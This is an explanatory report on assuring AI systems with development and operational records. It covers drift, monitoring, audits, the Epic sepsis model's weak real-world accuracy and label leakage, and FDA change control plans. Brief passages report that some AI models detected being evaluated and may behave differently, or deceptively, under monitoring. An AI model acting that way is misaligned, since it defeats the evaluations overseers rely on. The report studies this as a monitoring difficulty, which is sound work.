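# Using development and operational data to assure AI systems across their lifecycle

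## What development and operational data are and how assurance uses them

AI assurance means giving people who must rely on an AI system justified confidence in claims about it. These people may be nurses who act on its alerts, passengers in a car it steers, or regulators. Assurance starts with a claim, which is a statement about the system that could prove false. The evidence is the records and test results that bear on the claim. The argument is the explanation of why evidence from one time and place is good reason to expect the claim to hold where people will use the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Department of Defense, has a top-level claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. Narrower claims about accuracy, security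 or human oversight support it.

Development data are the records that an AI system's makers produce while they build it: training data and their origin, design choices, training runs and test results. Operational data are the records that accumulate while people use the system, such as usage logs, complaints, error rates and incident reports. A snapshot evaluation tests one version of a system, under set conditions, at one time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes such testing before release as the dominant way to evaluate machine learning. Lifecycle evidence is broader because it consists of records from both development and operation, which someone links to claims about the system and updates as the system or its use changes.

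### Six kinds of record

An invented example makes the kinds of record easier to distinguish. A gas company uses an AI system to read customers' messages and flag any that may report a leak, so that staff can answer them immediately.

Training data are the examples from which the model learned, together with the developer's notes on their source, labels and filtering. They could support the claim that the model never saw a voicemail transcript before release, which is a reason to distrust it on voicemail. But even a large number of typed messages in the training data could not support a claim that the model handles such messages correctly, because a model can learn the wrong pattern from good examples. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One described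 a "pixel to torque" problem, in which engineers struggle to tell whether the camera image, the training data or the model's internals caused a car to act wrongly. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), a separate review of 27 studies, points out that knowing where data came from does not prove the recorded values correct.

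An intended-use record is a written statement of the users, tasks, settings and limits a system was built for. The gas company's record might specify household customers who type messages in English on its website. A reviewer can use the record to show that a new use falls outside what the developer tested, but it is not evidence that people use the system only as intended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports this worry from experts who attended workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They said that whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes", and that the operator may not know who the users are.

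Feedback logs hold users' judgements, including ratings, complaints, corrections and overrides (cases where a person rejected the system's output). A well-documented complaint can prove that a failure happened, but even a large number of complaints cannot establish how often failures happen, because many people never report the ones they encounter. A participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. A customer whose leak report went unflagged may not know that software processed it.

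A usage log records who or what used the system, when, and with what input and output. It supports claims about how much the system is used and in what ways, but it cannot show that an output was right or what the user meant. It also omits use elsewhere, such as employees' use of AI services on personal accounts. Privacy commitments may prevent a company from sharing the log.

A trace is the step-by-step record of one run, including calls to other software. A transcript is the readable form of a trace from a language model's conversation or from an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools). Suppose the gas system looked up a customer's address, received an empty reply and dropped the alert. The trace would support a claim about where the error arose, but not about how the system behaves in general, because the same input can produce a different run the next time.

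Metrics are numbers computed regularly from other records, such as an error rate or the share of alerts that were right. If 60% of leak alerts were right in March and 40% in May, the company has good evidence that something changed. This metric doesn't count leaks the system failed to flag. Engineers sometimes attach a metric to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The metric is called a safety performance indicator if it has a threshold and crossing that threshold shows that a claim in the argument may be false.

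The weight of any of these records depends on exposure and coverage. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Three missed leaks in a hundred leak reports is a much higher failure rate than three in ten thousand. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that somebody recorded and examined. A product owner who analyses data from vehicle fleets told Gopinath and colleagues that the most violent crashes destroy the hardware that collects the data. A team can therefore study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which this person estimated accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. Adding more crashes in which the hardware survived would not fill that gap.

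### Joining the records

A complaint, a trace and a test result are evidence for the same claim only if they concern the same system, in the same period and setting. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for connecting evidence to deployment decisions, treats the configured system as the unit of evaluation: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, safeguards and operating context. A version number that identifies only the model would not show that a prompt had been rewritten, which may change behaviour as much as a new model would.

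A log without a version number is weak evidence because it can mix results from different versions of a system. Suppose the gas system handles 10,000 messages in a month and makes 500 errors, a rate of 5%, but the supplier installed an update halfway through the month. The old version made 100 errors in 5,000 messages (2%), and the new one made 400 in 5,000 (8%). The 5% figure matches neither version and understates the error rate of the one now running. Timestamps could separate the two sets of results if the company knew exactly when the update happened, but many updates reach different servers at different times. For systems that change continually, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires evidence to carry both timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions.

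Joined records can be kept as a register with one entry per claim. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that each entry include the scope of the claim, its assumptions, the strength and coverage of the evidence, the date, the responsible party and known blind spots. It warns against combining these into a single score, since a mathematical proof and an empirical test give different kinds of confidence. Srivastava adds an expiry date and a list of dependencies, so that a change to one component invalidates only the evidence that relied on it. No one has yet tested any of Srivastava's proposals empirically.

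The table shows one entry for the invented gas company, as written at release and as revised three months later.

| Field | 1 March (invented) | 1 June (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Flags at least 90% of messages that report a possible leak | Holds for typed messages; fails for voicemail |
| Version | 2.3, covering model, prompt and software | 2.3, unchanged |
| Setting | Household customers, English, web form | Web form only; staff handle voicemail |
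| Evidence | Release test: 952 of 1,000 leak messages flagged | Release test, plus review of logs: typed, 72 of 75; voicemail, 66 of 80 |
| What would overturn it | A new version, language or channel; a review sample clearly below 90% | The same conditions |

In April, the company had begun feeding voicemail transcripts into the system. Staff found the new channel in the usage log, saw from the intended-use record that it was outside the tested setting, and found nothing like it in the training data. They then read a random sample of messages from each channel, including messages the system had not flagged, since any leak it had missed would be among those.

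The system had caught 82.5% of the 80 leak reports left by voicemail. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 89%, entirely below the claimed 90%. For typed messages, the sample gave 96%, with an interval from about 89% to 99%. That alone would not establish the claim, but it agrees with the much larger release test, whose interval runs from about 94% to 96%. The company therefore keeps the claim for typed messages and withdraws it for voicemail, a difference that a single combined figure would have hidden.

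### How a snapshot evaluation goes out of date

The gas company's release test became weaker evidence when a new channel opened, even though nobody had changed the model. Other changes can also weaken a test's evidence. Developers may retrain the model, or a supplier may replace it. The surrounding software changes when an engineer edits a prompt or an agent receives a new tool. Users change their behavior as they learn what the system responds to, or find uses for it that its makers never considered. The world also changes as sensors wear, laws alter what counts as a correct answer, and attackers publish new ways around a safeguard.

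*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the most capable AI systems and their developers, warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, assurance about logging and access controls more slowly, and assurance about who may approve or stop a release most slowly. Their ranking rests on reasoning rather than measured rates, but it gives auditors a sensible order for repeating their work.

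Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that can make earlier test results wrong. The invented release test can illustrate both forms. Of its 1,000 leak messages, 900 named gas outright and 100 only described signs such as a hiss or a headache. The system flagged 98% of the explicit messages and 70% of the indirect ones:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95.2%.

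A year later more customers write indirectly, and the mix is 60 to 40. The system performs exactly as before on each type, yet the overall result falls:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%.

The claim of 90% is now false. Next, suppose the regulator tells gas companies to treat a yellow boiler flame, a sign of carbon monoxide, as they treat a leak. This changes the correct response to messages about yellow flames, but not the messages the company receives. For every 1,000 leak messages, the company also receives 100 about yellow flames, and the system flags none of them. The system now catches 868 of every 1,100 urgent messages, or 78.9%.

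These two forms of drift need different monitoring. Software could detect the new mix of messages by comparing incoming messages with the test set, without knowing any correct answers. Detecting the effect of the regulator's decision requires someone to label messages under the new rule. In real use, such labels, which engineers call ground truth, are often late, expensive or unavailable, and Rao and colleagues list their scarcity among the main barriers to monitoring.

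Retraining can also introduce drift. In a simulated study of aircraft hydraulics, described in a review by Gopinath and colleagues, sensors degraded over successive rounds of training. Recall, the share of real faults that the system caught, fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the corrupted data recovered much of the lost recall. Drawing on several studies, Gopinath and colleagues also warn that if bad data enter the baseline a monitor uses to judge new inputs, the monitor may miss the original problem. No single study has shown this whole sequence.

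### The case for testing before release

Snapshot evaluation still has advantages over monitoring. Test designers choose the cases, know the correct answers, and can include as many rare situations as they like. They can also run the test before the system has hurt anyone. Two systems tested on the same cases under the same conditions yield comparable results, whereas the usage logs of two products reflect different customers with different problems.

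Srivastava's account of risk helps to show which questions belong to testing. For one kind of failure in one configured system, expected loss per use is the product of three quantities:

E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × E[severity | harm and failure].

The probability of failure depends on the mix of cases the system meets, so operational data are the natural source for estimating it. The probability that a failure leads to harm depends on whether safeguards catch the failure. To estimate this second probability, engineers need to study failures, and a good system produces few. If the gas company receives 80 leak reports a month and the system misses 5% of them, engineers can test a backup check on about four real failures a month. They can instead test it on 500 deliberately mishandled messages in an afternoon. The formula leaves out harm from misuse and harm from a system that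 works as intended, which Srivastava treats separately.

The argument for early testing is even stronger for dangerous abilities. No responsible developer would wait to learn from usage logs whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that it can't, since it could mean that nobody capable had tried or that nobody had noticed. Gomez and colleagues conclude that examining the model itself provides the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but has the highest cost and adds the most friction to releases. A test that finds such an ability is conclusive, but the strength of a negative result depends on how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, which Gomez and colleagues would have auditors check.

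The objections to snapshot evaluation concern what people can conclude from a good result. Organisations can tune products to a known test, and Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's cheating on vehicle emissions. Rao and colleagues note that some AI models have detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. No laboratory reproduces the full variety of users, either. Snapshot evaluation can therefore support claims about what a given version can do and whether a given safeguard works when challenged, but a claim about how often things go wrong in a particular hospital or city needs records from that place.

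### What NIST learned about monitoring in practice

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, examined how well organisations can collect such records. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first drafted categories of monitoring from 23 papers. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and a larger one for the NIST AI Consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers.

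The result is a set of six categories, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Little research on how people and systems influence each other |
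| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Models that may behave deceptively under monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people, which incident reports miss |

Other problems affect all six. Participants found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and one complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A developer may not know how customers use its model, and those customers cannot inspect the model's internals. Each incident database applies its own criteria. Monitoring requires money and skilled staff, and a company that discloses a failure may bear the consequences alone.

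The report documents what practitioners and researchers consider difficult, based on notes that were near-verbatim at best. It does not measure how common each problem is. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, which suggests that people who run AI systems encounter human-factors problems that researchers have not yet studied much.

### What auditors ask for at each stage

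Several recent frameworks try to make the use of these scattered records routine. Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. During preparation, the developers write down the claims, the evidence each will need, and the events that will require a reassessment. They then test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the case for it. Once the system is in service, they monitor it, control its versions, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. Post-market monitoring is a provider's planned collection and review of data about products on sale or in service. European Union law requires it of some providers.

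Gomez and colleagues describe in more detail what an auditor would check at a company that builds the most capable models. The auditor starts with governance, looking for a case where the company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. For training data, the auditor traces a worrying output back to its source and confirms that filters removed known harmful content. During development, the central check is whether the company deployed the same version that passed the safety evaluation, which a cryptographic fingerprint can establish. Before release, the auditor reads the raw logs of red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose, and checks whether the fixes address root causes or only the particular prompts the testers used. After release, the auditor examines near misses and whether incidents led to any change.

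Such checks fail if the records no longer exist. Gomez and colleagues wrote a sample audit finding in which a company's routine deletion schedule had purged key data before the investigation began. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, supports keeping documentation while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. Contributors to NTIA's consultation suggested periods of three and seven years.

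The record also includes people's memories, which fade. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process in which outside assessors interview everyone from executives to affected communities, collect data, code and documents, and grade both how a team worked and what it produced. They distinguish assurance, which accompanies development and aims at improvement, from audits, which mostly judge results afterwards, though other researchers use "audit" for both. They tried the process on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, where three successive teams had worked on development and knowledge had been lost between them. In a second trial, on a private firm's tool for tagging documents, the developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, a problem that an early assessment could have caught at little expense.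 A colleague of those users described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

The trials show that interviews can uncover real problems. They provide less evidence about the other half of the method, because Kim and colleagues did not obtain the systems' data, performance results or documentation. Outside assessors often lack such access. Brundage and colleagues account for this in a scale of four assurance levels. Higher levels involve deeper access and less reliance on the company's own claims. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

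The research literature has a similar gap between development and operation. None of the 27 studies of AI in vehicles, industrial equipment and other embedded systems that Gopinath and colleagues reviewed covered the whole lifecycle. The most common approach was monitoring during operation, which was only weakly linked to checks on how the data and model were produced. Evidence also seldom reached the people who work with the systems. Only one study reported warning an operator that an input was unlike anything the model had learned, and none examined what operators do with such a warning.

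## A hospital sepsis alarm that worked worse in use than its developer reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Patients do better when treatment starts early, but staff often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model to warn staff before sepsis set in, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model against one hospital's records, it ranked patients by risk much less accurately than Epic had reported. Most of its apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

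### What the model learned to predict

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a patient and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The facts come from the electronic record and cover personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines, including antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Each hospital sets its own threshold, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

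Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters. For training, each patient needed a label stating whether sepsis occurred and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two problems with these labels. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

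Such labels do not match the intended use, which is to warn staff about sepsis they have not yet noticed. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis or billed for it, that patient counted as not having sepsis in the training data, and the model learned to give similar patients low scores. A score that rose five minutes before a doctor ordered antibiotics would count as a correct prediction, even though it would have helped the doctor very little.

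### The test at Michigan

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

In June 2021 a team at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, published an independent test of the alarm in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team defined sepsis by criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and used only scores from before a patient met those criteria. The AUROC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, the results work out as follows for every 1,000 hospital stays.

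| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that set off an alert, here 22 of 66, or 33%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 22 of 181, or 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and people tend to start ignoring alarms when so many are false. Most of the 22 had received timely antibiotics anyway. Only about five stays in every 1,000 involved a patient with sepsis whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time.

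Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company argued that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. In a statement to MedCity News (2021), Epic added that the study had left out the "required fine tuning" that comes before real use. It also pointed out that the model would probably have found 183 patients (the five in every 1,000) whom staff might otherwise have missed.

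Epic's point about thresholds is fair for the number of alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 44 cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account. The model also raised 6,971 alerts in total, so one in 38 was for one of the 183 patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset, and he did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic's figure may well have been correct for sepsis as Epic had defined it, but hospitals were relying on the model for something else.

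### Predictions made after doctors had acted

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made too late to be useful. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each case of sepsis, the researchers looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then scored the model three times, on successively shorter stretches of the record.

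| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest count, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study.

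Kamran and colleagues attribute much of the apparent accuracy to label leakage. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The antibiotics enter the electronic record, and the model raises its risk score in response. If the patient meets the sepsis criteria an hour later, the log shows a correct prediction with an hour's warning, even though the model relied on the doctor's decision to start treatment.

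Epic's model may also have done worse early in a hospital stay because it had less data to use, as any model would. The typical record held 22 laboratory and medication orders when the first sign of treatment appeared, and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data therefore probably accounts for much of the drop, and reliance on doctors' decisions for some of the rest. The orders are also an imperfect sign that doctors suspect sepsis, since doctors sometimes request the same tests for other reasons.

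### Outcomes that the alarm itself changes

When staff respond to alerts, they change the outcomes later used to evaluate the model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) analyse this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would fall ill without treatment. Another 20 patients fall ill without being flagged. Staff treat everyone the model flagged and prevent half of the 40 cases. The log then shows 20 correct alerts out of 100, although the model was right about 40. Its measured sensitivity is 50% (20 of 40), although its true sensitivity was 67% (40 of 60). More effective treatment would lower both measured figures further.

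Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the model changed the overall rate of illness:

corrected predictive value = observed predictive value − (change in illness rate ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the example, the illness rate fell by 20 in 1,000, a change of −0.02, and the model flagged a tenth of the patients. The corrected value is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, which is the true figure. The change is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the alerts. Analysts have to know the effect of the treatment and account for everything that influences both who receives it and who falls ill. The method recovered the right answers in simulations, but it handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not yet work for a score that changes every 15 minutes.

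For this reason, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns against treating a low AUROC after deployment as proof that a model does harm, and mentions the Michigan test as a result that might have a harmless explanation. A harmful model can also keep a high AUROC. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients may die as predicted. At Michigan, the harmless explanation looks weak because, as Kamran and colleagues note, the earlier test produced similar results when it left out the hospital stays in which the model could have generated alerts.

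Alerts can also make a sepsis model look better than it is. Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, combines organ failure with suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help a patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis at their hospitals did not rise after the new alerts began.

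A randomised trial avoids these difficulties by comparing similar patients with and without visible alerts. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran one in its emergency department with the first version of Epic's model, sending alerts to both doctors and pharmacists. Flagged patients got antibiotics significantly faster when staff could see the alert, and those who received early antibiotics spent more days alive and out of hospital than the group under standard care. This is good evidence that a weak predictor can help when a hospital builds a sound routine around it. It does not show that the alerts help elsewhere, and Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. Ansari and colleagues add that hiding alerts from some patients' doctors becomes harder to justify once the alerts are part of normal care.

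### The first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan Medicine paused the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert counts from four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. The share of patients who set off an alert on an average day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

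Some of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the same 953 patients with alerts had stayed and only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a 43% rise in the daily number of alerts.

The episode is a clear example of drift in a model's inputs. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so it is unknown whether the alerts also became less accurate. But a hospital can count alerts without waiting for a diagnosis. Across the 24 hospitals, the daily total had stayed between 863 and 983 for ten weeks before it reached 1,042 in the third week after the first case. A control chart, which marks the limits of normal variation, could have shown the change then.

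### The redesigned model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company released it in 2022. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3 labels instead of billing codes and replaced the single formula with a combination of many small decision trees. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

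All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did so. They switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. Over 227,091 encounters, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This time the results also agreed with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

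The comparison somewhat favours the new version, which was trained on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to score it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy against three definitions. They ran it at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, and hid the scores from staff so that they could not react to them. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's and 0.85 for the CDC's. The model's accuracy therefore does not depend on Sepsis-3 alone. However, the Sepsis-3 figure dropped to 0.75 when they discarded every score that came after the first lactate order, which suggests that some of the model's accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicions.

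False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, and between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. For every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the model raised about 190 alerts and caught 25 of 41 cases. That is a similar number of alerts to the 2021 test but a much larger share of cases caught, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. The new version gives unreliable scores during the first hour if no blood count is available, and the 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in that window. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

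Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Had Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended, and nobody could have predicted this from Emory's excellent results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison, in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* likewise reports that the accuracy of Epic's prediction models in general varied widely in outside tests, and was lower than Epic had reported. These findings are the main argument for local validation, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it.

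Measured performance also depends on how researchers count scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. They first used the usual method, which takes one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. An emergency-department study they cite reported an AUROC of 0.90 with a similar method.

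This method ignores false alarms that come more than eight hours before sepsis begins. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested, for every hour of a stay, whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 for individual predictions over the same period, but they had retrained the model and averaged the results differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to avoid overloading staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

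The new training label may still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and stated when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model that gave three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would have alerted these clinicians four hours after they wanted to begin treatment.

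### Who held the records

The problem could have been found before any hospital used the model from Epic's development records, which included the rule for labelling a case, the rule for dating its onset, and the list of inputs, including antibiotics. Epic told Jercich that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. If so, a hospital could have checked the labels against its own purpose and seen that they recorded when clinicians acted. Outside researchers and patients lacked this access because the model was proprietary.

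The hospitals' operational records included the time of every score and every order for antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests. Comparing these times would have shown what share of alerts arrived after a doctor had already acted. The calculation doesn't require an agreed definition of sepsis or a wait for diagnoses or bills, so a hospital could have done it within weeks of installing the model. Michigan had suitable records from October 2018, more than two years before its first test appeared. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham would have produced the same information before any nurse received an alert.

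Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis tool in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

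## United States rules for medical AI that is updated after clearance

When Epic redesigned its sepsis model, hospitals needed to test the new version because results for the old one were weak evidence of how it would perform. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, faces this problem with every AI device whose maker wants to keep improving it. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

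The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product. A company normally needs a new clearance before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change, so a company that retrained every three months might have to file four applications a year.

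The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

### The three parts of a change plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes what a plan for an AI device should contain, though its recommendations are not binding. Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, is an example of a device with such a plan. The software analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that doctors struggle to tell apart from about 200 related diseases. Its output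 is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". According to the FDA's database, Imvaria applied in June 2025 to add a change plan to Fibresolve, which it already had permission to sell. FDA (2025) cleared the device with its plan on 7 November.

The plan begins with a description of modifications, which the FDA wants to be a short list of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will make each change, whether all customers will get the same version, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining on more data and accepting images from another make of scanner. The plan cannot include a new intended use. Imvaria's plan lists three changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and lung-function tests, provided that the software still uses the CT scan.

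The modification protocol then sets out how the company will make and test each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself, including how users will learn of it and, where relevant, how the company will monitor the new version in use. Imvaria has to repeat the kind of statistical analysis it used for the original device and show that the new version is at least "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin.

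The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks. For a new architecture, Imvaria lists better performance and generalisability as the benefit and a loss of either as the risk. The entry is only a few words long, at least in the public summary.

Once a new version is ready, the company checks that the plan lists the change and that the version has passed the tests. It then records the change in its quality system and releases the update. If the version fails, the company cannot use the plan to release it. Departing from a plan generally makes a device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. The agency also recommends that companies tell users on the label about the plan and any changes made under it.

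### The first update to Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of Fibresolve. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper. It dates the change plan to the product's original authorisation, but the FDA's letter shows that the plan came with the November 2025 clearance.

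Version 2 adds a model that combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out). If the lung measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had IPF. Version 1 found 34 of the 83, and version 2 found 37. Among the 217 patients with other lung diseases, version 1 wrongly flagged 29 and version 2 flagged 26.

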